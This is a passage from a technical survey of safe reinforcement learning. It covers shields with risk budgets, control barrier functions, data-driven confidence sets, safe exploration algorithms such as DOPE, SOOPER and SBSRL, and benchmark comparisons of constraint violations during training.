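| Training | Wins with shield removed | Wins with shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
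| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the agents performed about equally well and never lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained without one performed best, and the agents trained with one also had more collisions in periodic tests during training. The unshielded agent had learned to avoid collisions from its own crashes. A shield prevents those crashes and so removes that experience, which penalties for blocked actions only partly replaced.

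### A shield with a risk budget

A shield can bound the total risk if it remembers how much the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $b$ to the state, the largest probability of failure still allowed from there. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget $b(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

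$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le b, \qquad b(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

The first condition keeps the average budget from growing. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s'$, so the agent never enters a state with a budget that no policy can meet. An unsafe state has a budget of 1.

In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. If the agent takes B, it fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with budget $b'$. The first condition becomes $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,b' \le 0.1$, so $b'$ must be zero. The agent can then take only A, and its total probability of failure is exactly 0.1. If the agent takes A first, the budget stays at 0.1 and the agent can still use B later.

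Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this enlarged environment fails with probability at most the initial budget, both during and after training. Every policy iterate therefore satisfies $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ with no added slack, where $J_C$ is the true, undiscounted failure probability. They report that their agent stayed safe throughout training in every test environment, the largest of which had about 100,000 states.

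The theorem requires exact transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, which is more than the water-tank shield needs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this requirement "seldom met in practice" and builds its shields from sampled data instead.

### Tests in MiniGridSafe

Writing a formal model takes skills that many reinforcement learning researchers lack. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) offers two tools to make shielding easier. TempestPy is a library that calculates shields and connects them to standard training software. MiniGridSafe is a set of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving adversaries. It automatically generates the shield's model from each world's definition.

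The experiments compared shielded and unshielded training in two of these worlds, averaging five runs for each setting. All agents used PPO, and the shielded ones used a version that accepts a list of allowed actions.

In the first world, the agent has to reach a goal near lava. On slippery tiles it slides north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either threshold, the agent earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

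In the second world, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield had a threshold of zero and treated the adversary as a worst-case opponent, as in the water-tank game, although the adversary actually followed a set patrol route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and its number of captures rose steadily.

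The environment and the shield's model come from the same definition, so these tests show how well a shield works when its model is exact, but not how modelling errors affect it. The shields also list every state individually, which restricts them to small worlds. Pranger and Könighofer plan to address this next.

A stricter threshold can slow learning. In a similar test, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) had a simulated drone deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it aside. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but with a threshold of zero the drone flew all the way around the buildings. The drone learned faster and received more reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

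### Control barrier functions

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so engineers cannot list every state of a game. Control theorists use control barrier functions for the same purpose. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The state $x$ changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, such as a motor command. The controller may use any input for which

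$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The state may approach the boundary quickly while it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the boundary it may not move outwards.

Suppose a robot controls its own velocity, $h$ is its distance from a wall in metres, and $\alpha(h) = h$ per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. If the learned policy outputs an approach speed of 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, a filter reduces it to 2 metres per second, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. The filter acts as a post-shield, and $h$ plays the role of the winning region.

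Ames and colleagues state the theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set forever if it starts there. As with shields, the result holds whatever the learner proposes. It assumes that $f$ and $g$ are known exactly and that some available input satisfies the condition in every state. For a car that controls only its acceleration, the barrier function must account for braking as well as distance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that a valid barrier function is often hard to find.

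Errors in the model have a milder effect here than in the water-tank game. Noise or a modelling error can push the system out of the safe set, but the same condition then drives it back. This recovery helps only if the boundary includes a safety margin, so that crossing it does not mean a collision.

Learning algorithms also act at separate moments, while the theorem assumes continuous control. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, bound the difference for a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. With time step $\Delta t$ and $\alpha(h) = ah$ for a constant $a$, after $k$ steps

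$$h_k \ge (1 - a\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{a\,\Delta t}$$

where $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest error that one step can introduce. The first term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the bound allows the point to end up slightly outside the safe set. The possible overshoot disappears as the time step gets shorter.

Yang and colleagues train a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and a reward for respecting the barrier, then remove the filter. The real robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without it. No theorem guarantees that the robot is safe without the filter, and the Snake agents are a reason to test such a policy carefully before relying on it. *CAPSULE* (2026) criticises earlier barrier methods for reinforcement learning because researchers had tested them only in simple settings or had assumed known dynamics.

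## Guarantees from data when the model is unknown

A shield's safety depends on the accuracy of its model, and engineers rarely know every probability that affects safety. They can estimate the probabilities from data, but the estimates may be too optimistic. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will include no crash, and a shield built on the resulting estimate of zero would treat the action as perfectly safe. A confidence set, which contains every model reasonably consistent with the data, guards against this error because the agent has to be safe in all of those models.

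### One confidence set for the whole run

In a finite environment, the simplest confidence set gives each unknown transition probability a range. A standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with probability at least $1-\tau$. With $\psi$ unknown transitions, all the ranges are correct at once with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$, so setting $\tau = \omega/\psi$ keeps the overall error probability at or below $\omega$.

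Covering many transitions at once raises the upper limit on the crash probability only slightly. For a single transition and $\omega = 0.05$, 1,000 trials without a crash give a limit of 0.37%. Covering 500 transitions with the same overall $\omega$ raises it to 0.99%. The limit for 500 transitions would be 9.4% with 100 trials and about 0.1% with 10,000.

The rest of the argument adds no chance of error, because if the true model is in the set, a policy that is safe in every model in the set is safe in reality. When the set is fixed before training starts, the same $\omega$ covers any number of policy updates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, by contrast, attach an error probability to each update of their safety critic.

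### Robust shields

The shield with a risk budget, described earlier, needs exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) replaces them with ranges. It uses a robust MDP, in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the worst probabilities within the ranges.

As before, the state includes a budget $b$ for the remaining risk. The agent chooses each action $a$ with some probability $\pi(a)$ and assigns a budget $b_a(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts the choice if

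$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, b_a(s') \le b, \qquad b_a(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the probability distributions that fit the ranges, and the lower limit $\beta(s')$ now allows for the worst adversary.

Suppose that the budget is 0.1, that action A is always safe, and that the data put the failure probability of action B between 0.05 and 0.15. The shield can't always allow B, because B's failure probability could be as high as 0.15. It can let the agent choose B with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and A otherwise, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.15 = 0.1$. That uses up the budget, so the agent must choose A from then on. If more data narrow the range to 0.09 to 0.11, the agent may choose B with a probability of about 0.91.

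By the soundness theorem, every policy the shield accepts fails with probability at most the initial budget, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges. This guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\omega$, for a finite number of samples and for every policy used during training. It also requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and a starting state from which some policy can meet the limit even in the worst case. With too little data, no such policy exists and the shield can't be built.

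No number of samples can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible, so the engineer must also know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If that probability is 0.01, about 1,000 identical results are enough to rule out a second outcome in the 500-transition example. A brake that fails once in 10,000 uses would violate this assumption, and the shield could treat the failure as impossible.

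### How much reward the robust shield gives up

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is close to the least restrictive possible for the robust MDP. If $\beta$ is exact, an agent using the shield can still earn any reward that a policy could earn while staying safe under every adversary. When the shield uses a simplified set of states, this result requires each simplified history to correspond to only one real history.

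The comparison with the best safe policy in the true environment is much weaker, and it takes far more data to be useful than the safety theorem does. For $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose some policy stays 0.05 below the failure limit in every model in the set. The theorem then limits the loss to a tenth of the largest possible difference in return only if the estimated transition distributions are within about 0.00001 of the truth. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, this takes roughly ten billion samples for each action in each state.

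The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with $\omega = 0.05$ and at most 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever there were enough data to build them, but small samples were not enough in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Shields built on point estimates often gave high reward but frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate samples. With more data, the robust shields gave nearly as much reward as a shield built from the true model.

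Each safety measurement was an average over three random seeds, with 15 episodes per seed. Even 45 episodes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. The tests can therefore reveal a badly unsafe shield, but the claim that the failure rate is low depends on the theorem.

The samples came from a simulator that can try any action in any state. Collecting them on real equipment would mean trying the dangerous actions thousands of times. The ranges describe the simulator, and the stated confidence doesn't cover any difference between the simulator and reality.

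### Learned shields without a confidence set

Other shields learn a model during training but do not bound its error, even probabilistically. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) train a neural network to predict future camera images, rewards and safety violations. At each step, the shield uses the network to simulate several possible futures under the current policy. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy trained to minimise cost takes over.

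Their first theorem gives the number of simulated futures needed to estimate the risk when the simulation uses the true dynamics. The second allows a learned model. To estimate the risk of a violation within $n$ steps to an error of $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\omega$, it requires

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\omega} \ \text{ simulated futures, and } \quad D_{KL} \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n^2} \ \text{ in every state}$$

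where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the true dynamics. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\omega = 0.01$ and 20 steps, 1,060 futures are enough, but the divergence must be below 0.0000125 everywhere. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and note that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space. The finite-sample part of the guarantee therefore covers the simulated futures, not the real data behind the model.

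The error probability also applies to each check separately. In a run of a million steps with $\omega = 0.01$, about 10,000 checks could be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. When a check detects danger, the agent is safe only if the backup policy has already learned to be safe.

The table gives the average number of violations during training in three simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli tested three versions of their method, each with a different penalty for unsafe behaviour, and a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of learned model.

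| Task and training length | Learned shield, range of three versions | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9,354 to 13,937 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 29,720 to 30,839 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11,423 to 14,500 | 28,639 |

The learned shield roughly halved the violations but left thousands of them, and its agents earned less reward.

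The algorithm in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a shield that allows everything. After every 1,000 episodes, it builds a simplified model from all the recorded episodes and computes a new shield from that model. During training, the model treats an action it has never seen as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. The final shield treats such actions as unsafe.

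The learned model converges to the true one only as data grows without limit. Tappler and colleagues state that models learned from finite data have no guarantees, and that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others. In 24 slippery grid worlds with pits, agents consistently fell into pits in early episodes. The shield later reduced falls in the larger versions of two of the three layouts. It made almost no difference in the third, where agents easily found safe paths without it.

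### Learning outward from a safe starting policy

A safe starting policy lets an agent collect its own data without first trying dangerous actions. The agent still needs an incentive to leave that policy, since a purely cautious agent would follow it forever and learn little about the alternatives. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, combine pessimism about cost with optimism about reward and about the transition probabilities. Their method works as follows in each episode:

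1. The algorithm computes a range for every cost, reward and transition probability from the data so far.
2. It adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each action, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials of the action in that state.
3. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward, which shrinks at the same rate.
4. It searches for the policy and the model within the ranges that together give the highest reward, while the penalised cost stays within $d$.

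Choosing a favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe. The cost penalty prevents this because it is at least as large as any difference in cost between the chosen model and the true one. So if all the ranges are correct, a policy whose penalised cost is within the limit is safe. Bura and colleagues prove that all $K$ policies in a run satisfy $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ with probability at least $1-5\omega$, where $\omega$ is the error probability in their individual bounds.

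At first the penalties are so large that no policy passes. The agent then runs the starting policy, whose expected cost $c^0$ it must know. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, this phase lasts on the order of

$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d-c^0)^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithms. For 3 states, 2 actions, 6 steps and a margin of 2.4, the formula gives about 4,000. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, it gives 400 million.

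DOPE was tested on a circle of three states, on a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets, and on a third environment. In the first two, averaged over 20 runs, DOPE's policies never exceeded the limit on expected cost, while an optimistic algorithm without the cost penalty often exceeded it. The earlier method of Liu and colleagues was equally safe but kept its starting policy much longer and earned less reward.

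### The price of a small margin

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how an agent can learn faster from a starting policy that is barely safe. Let $\xi_0 = d - c^0$ be the margin of the starting policy and $\xi$ the largest margin that any policy achieves. The reward lost over $K$ episodes by DOPE+, a successor to DOPE, grows as $\sqrt{K}/\xi_0 + 1/\xi_0^2$. The paper's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin and uses it as the new starting policy. Its loss grows as $\sqrt{K}/\xi + 1/(\xi_0\xi)$.

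With $\xi_0 = 0.01$, $\xi = 1$ and a million episodes, the formulas give 110,000 for DOPE+ and 1,100 for MA-OPS, leaving out factors such as the number of states. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

With high probability, the guarantee holds for all episodes at once, but it bounds only the expected cost averaged over a random choice between two policies. Suppose the limit is 5, the starting policy has an expected cost of 3, and the data show only that a new policy has an expected cost of at most 9. In each episode, the algorithm runs the starting policy with probability 2/3 and the new one with probability 1/3, since $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 9 = 5$. This mixture policy keeps the expected cost before the draw within the limit, but the agent may then follow a policy with an expected cost as high as 9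 for the whole episode. The method is therefore unsuitable when every executed policy must be safe.

Without a known safe policy, the best available results limit the total violation but don't prevent it. An earlier algorithm in Zuo and Stradi's comparison keeps the total to order $1/\xi^4$ however long the run, and $1/\xi^4$ is 10,000 when $\xi = 0.1$. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows unsafe policies during a first phase of fixed length and proves that, with high probability, all later policies are safe. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations throughout exploration and bounds the sum of the excess cost over all steps.

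### Continuous states and a backup policy

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so the agent can't count how often it has visited each state. To generalise from nearby data, it has to assume that the dynamics are smooth. A Gaussian process, a statistical model for unknown functions, predicts the next state with an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ that is small near the data and large elsewhere. The confidence set contains every dynamics function that stays within a multiple of $\sigma_n$ of the prediction.

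SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses such a set to compute a pessimistic cost estimate, which determines when its safe backup policy takes over. The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the backup would take over. The reward at that point is a low estimate of what the backup would earn, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can safely earn more itself.

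Its safety guarantee for the whole run, described with the safety critics, rests on the following assumptions:

- The noise is independent and Gaussian.
- Dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known constants allow.
- A known number $B$ bounds how complicated the dynamics are, in a measure called the RKHS norm.
- The backup policy is safe in every model in the initial set, and from every state it costs no more than the best constrained policy.

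Even with these assumptions, the switching rule appears to have the weakness that a risk budget corrects. In the four-step example used for probabilistic shields, suppose the backup always chooses the safe action A, a failure costs 1, and the limit is 0.11. The rule allows the risky action B at every step, because an agent that has survived has no cost so far and B adds an expected cost of only 0.1. As before, always choosing B leads to failure with probability 0.34, about three times the limit, even if the model is exact. The same can happen with Gaussian noise, for example when B stops a robot so close to a ledge that noise pushes it over one time in ten. The rule works when nothing is random, because the cost so far and the predicted cost then add up to the true total.

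The theorem is also extremely pessimistic. It adds about 8,900 times the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step when $\gamma = 0.99$, costs are at most 1, the state has four dimensions, the noise is 0.1 and the confidence multiple is 3. Keeping the increase in the estimated total cost to at most 1 would require the uncertainty to be about 1/90,000 of the noise, which would take roughly 8 billion repeated measurements.

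The experiments replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used the disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty. The true dynamics aren't guaranteed to lie within these uncertainty estimates, so the theorem doesn't cover the tested version. SOOPER nevertheless kept its average cost within the limit throughout training in all five main simulated tasks, each run with five seeds. The starting policies came from simulators with deliberately altered dynamics. SOOPER also met the limit when it learned to balance a pole from camera images and when it started from a policy trained on recorded data.

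SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and it stayed within the cost limit in five runs. These are good results for average cost, but they do not test the case where the switching rule fails.

### Checking a policy against sampled models

Vignola and colleagues avoid the switching rule by checking the whole policy before each episode. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and adjusts them as data arrive so that they stay within the confidence set. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ in every sampled model. If at least one sample differs from the true dynamics by no more than $\zeta$, the reduction $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the resulting difference in cost, so the policy is also safe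 under the true dynamics.

They prove that this keeps every episode's policy within the limit with probability at least $1-2\omega$. Besides the prior knowledge described earlier, which includes a known bound $B$ on the error of the initial model, the theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise. For a $D$-dimensional state and episodes of $T$ steps with noise $\sigma_w$, the reduction and the required number of samples are

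$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{D}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}, \qquad M \ge \frac{\log \omega}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-D(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required match gets closer. With $D = 4$, $T = 100$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, a reduction of 1 requires a sample within 0.000005 of the true dynamics everywhere. For $B = 3$ and $\omega = 0.01$, the second formula gives 300 million samples even if $\phi(\zeta)$ is set to zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

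SBSRL explores by requiring each policy to visit sufficiently uncertain states, and it stops when no safe policy can do so. Under further smoothness assumptions, it provably ends with a policy that is nearly the best among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. There may be a better policy that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit at every iteration in all five runs of each task. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the limit in both tasks. This is direct evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters, although SBSRL used too few samples for the theorem to explain the result.

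A neural-network version also learned on a real race car, starting from recorded driving data. It stayed within the limit in three runs, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, so the car could stay within the limit without avoiding every collision. The networks are not samples from the theorem's Gaussian process, and nothing ensures that at least one of them is close enough to the true dynamics.

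### Known movements, unknown hazards

The guarantee can cover every step instead of an average if the effects of each action are already known. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) studies a rover whose movements are known exactly but which has to learn which places are safe. Turchetta and colleagues used Gaussian processes for this problem, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, instead takes a weighted average of nearby measurements, which it can update in constant time.

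The rover starts in a set of known safe states. It may enter a new state only if the measurements and the assumed smoothness show that the state is safe, and only if it has a safe way in and back out. By the theorem, the rover is never in an unsafe state, with probability at least $1-\omega$. This guarantee requires a known limit $L$ on how fast safety changes with distance and a known bound on the measurement noise.

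With the settings used in the experiments, ten measurements near a point give an error margin of about 0.14, and 1,000 measurements reduce it to 0.087. The margin never falls below 0.08, because averaging over neighbouring points introduces an error that more data can't remove.

CoLSafe-MDP had no violations on a random 20 × 20 grid or on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain. An earlier Gaussian-process method had none on the grid and one on the Martian map. Murali and colleagues report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states there, nearly three times as many as the earlier method. These can't all be distinct cells, because the map has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. Murali and colleagues used the same settings on both maps and did not show that the Martian terrain satisfies the assumed $L$.

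### When an assumption is wrong

The error probability $\omega$ accounts for unlucky data but not for false assumptions. If safety on the rover's map can change by 0.2 per unit of distance instead of the assumed 0.08, the average of nearby measurements may be wrong by up to 0.2. More data would still shrink the stated margin towards 0.08, which could be smaller than the actual error. A value of $B$ that is too small has a similar effect in SOOPER and SBSRL. Measurements can show that $L$ or $B$ is too small, but no finite number of them can prove that it is large enough, because an unknown function can change sharply between the measured points.

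The guarantees also depend on the noise model. Delays in a car's motors and sensors make the next state depend on earlier states and commands, so errors at successive steps are no longer independent. Vignola and colleagues partly addressed this by giving their agent the last five measurements. DOPE doesn't require Gaussian noise, but it assumes that transition probabilities stay the same throughout training. If a tyre wears down, old data can make the ranges narrow but wrong.

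An unsafe starting policy causes harm immediately. DOPE would run it for the whole initial phase, which could last thousands of episodes, without checking whether its stated cost is correct. In the coin-toss example, if the starting policy's true cost is 4 instead of 3, the expected cost can rise to 5.67, above the limit of 5. SOOPER would switch to the unsafe policy when it predicts danger.

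## Side-by-side tests of violations during training

The tested versions of these methods usually break some of their theorems' assumptions, so a user can't tell from the theorems alone which method will cause the least harm. Some researchers have therefore run several families of methods on the same tasks. Shields and filters with a correct model had no failures, as their theorem predicts. Among methods that need no model, those with stronger theorems did not reliably have fewer violations. In Safety Gym, an early standard benchmark, CPO exceeded the cost limit by far more than Lagrangian methods did, even though it has a bound on the cost of each new policy, which they lack.

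### Four measures of safety

Most papers report the final cost, which is the average cost per episode of the last iterate. Three other measures cover the whole run:

- the cost averaged over all of training;
- the cumulative number of failures, or the total cost;
- the share of policy iterates whose expected cost is above the limit.

The table applies these measures to three invented runs of 1,000 episodes with a limit of 25.

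| Cost per episode during training | Final cost | Average cost | Total cost | Iterates above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 20 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 80 for the first 40% of the run, then 10 | 10 | 38 | 38,000 | 40% |
| 0 and 50 in turn, ending on 0 | 0 | 25 | 25,000 | 50% |

The first run has the highest final cost of the three, but it is the only one that never exceeds the limit. In the third run, as in the two-armed example, the violations are not visible in the average cost.

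Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They prefer it to a sum of the costs above the limit because every unsafe step does harm, even in an episode that stays within the limit. They concede that the cost rate cannot distinguish a run with steady costs from one whose costs vary widely.

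The cost rate also doesn't show whether unsafe steps are consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) shows two paths with similar total cost, one with up to eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone and the other with at most three. The paper proposes measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, separately for each third of training. Averages can also hide rare bad outcomes. In two robot tasks in *SHAPO* (2026), both the standard algorithms and the paper's modified versions lowered the average cost, but only the modified versions consistently reduced the highest costs.

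The share of iterates above the limit is the measure closest to what safe exploration requires, but it is hard to measure accurately because each policy runs for only a few episodes. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy has an expected cost of 20 per episode, with a standard deviation of 50. Over 30 episodes, its average cost will exceed the limit about 29% of the time, even though its expected cost is below it.

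### Safety Gym: CPO against Lagrangian methods

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing how well agents avoid dangerous mistakes while learning. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Each of three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) can be tested on these three tasks at two difficulty levels with hazards, which gives 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

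Each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a run meets the limit on average if its cost rate (average cost per step) is at most 0.025. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds per task, for 10 million steps with the point and car robots and 100 million with Doggo. Besides PPO, they used TRPO (a trust-region method that ignores cost) and a Lagrangian version of each. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO without constraints scores 1.

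| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the final excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO's cost rate was also about two and a half times theirs. With Doggo, CPO's final excess was slightly larger than unconstrained PPO's. Achiam, who led the work on CPO, also co-wrote this comparison, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the result contradicts the earlier one. They attribute it to approximation errors in CPO and infer that these tasks are harder than those in the first CPO experiments. They also left out the failure predictor that CPO used in most of those experiments, and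 this omission may have made CPO look somewhat worse.

The Lagrangian methods kept cost low but earned less reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward with Doggo, and a robot that has not learned to walk has few chances to run into hazards. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian still earned 57% of PPO's reward while removing almost all of the excess cost, so a failure to learn does not fully explain its low cost there.

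### Later comparisons of methods without a model

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and algorithms. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, provides ready-made algorithms for such tests.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of test to graphics processors, which made many more runs practical. They ran eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds, 500 million steps per run and a limit of 25. The table shows how often the final policies met the limit in these 24 task versions.

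| Method | How it handles cost | Versions within the limit | Highest final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,245 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty of 1 per unit | 12 | 418 |
| P3O | Penalty that rises after violations | 17 | 29.0 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian with damped multiplier | 19 | 26.5 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 20 | 32.5 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 23 | 25.3 |

When the fixed penalty method exceeded the limit, the violation was large, as the theory of fixed penalties suggests. Violations by the other constrained methods in the table were mostly small, so the difference between 19 and 23 successes is a poor measure of harm. PPOLag often earned low reward.

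Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the cost limit during training, for four methods on the easiest version of each task. In Humanoid Velocity, a robot must run without going too fast. P3O ended with a cost of 19.3, below the limit of 25, but its excess during training averaged more than 25 per episode. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the cost limit during training and finished well below it. FOCOPS never exceeded it, but earned less than a tenth of PPOLag's reward because it barely learned the task. In two of the navigation tasks, all four methods had noticeable violations. PPOPID had a smaller excess than PPOLag wherever either exceeded the limit, which is what its damped multiplier is meant to achieve.

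The ranking by reward depended heavily on tuning. Lowering one general PPO setting raised PPOLag's reward on a box-pushing task from 25 to 81, well above FOCOPS's, with the cost still at the limit. The number of seeds also matters. The 95% confidence interval of a final score extended about 40% of the average either way with three seeds, compared with 22% with five. Safety Gym's three seeds are therefore too few to rank methods on a single task, but its overall averages combine 54 runs per algorithm, so the large gap between 0.59 and 0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance.

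A smaller test reversed Safety Gym's ordering. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared CPO, a primal-dual Lagrangian method and a new method, RL-SGF, on two simulated systems with five seeds. One system was a point whose velocity the agent controls directly. The paper reports the share of safe policies during training, which few other comparisons do. The primal-dual method had significant violations on both systems, while CPO and RL-SGF stayed safe. CPO may have done better because costs are easier to estimate in such simple systems. That would fit Ray and colleagues' explanation, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

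The choice of limit can also change the result. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that PPO-Lagrangian was less safe and earned less reward with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian adapted reliably to limits of 15, 25 and 35. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for every method it compares. No policy can then have a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the standard Lagrangian theorems do not apply. That paper's main table also gives only final results, averaged over 50 episodes. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, those 50 episodes are 0.25% of the training run.

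### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Methods that check each action against a known model have a much stronger guarantee, and their authors can test it directly. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of enforcing the same set of safe actions:

- Masking lets the agent choose only from the safe actions, like a pre-shield.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for another safe action, which may be random or come from a backup controller.
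- Projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action, like the filter in the robot-and-wall example.

Three protection methods were tested on balancing a pendulum and on stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All three methods had no failures during training. Without protection, the same algorithms failed during training and continued to fail after they had converged.

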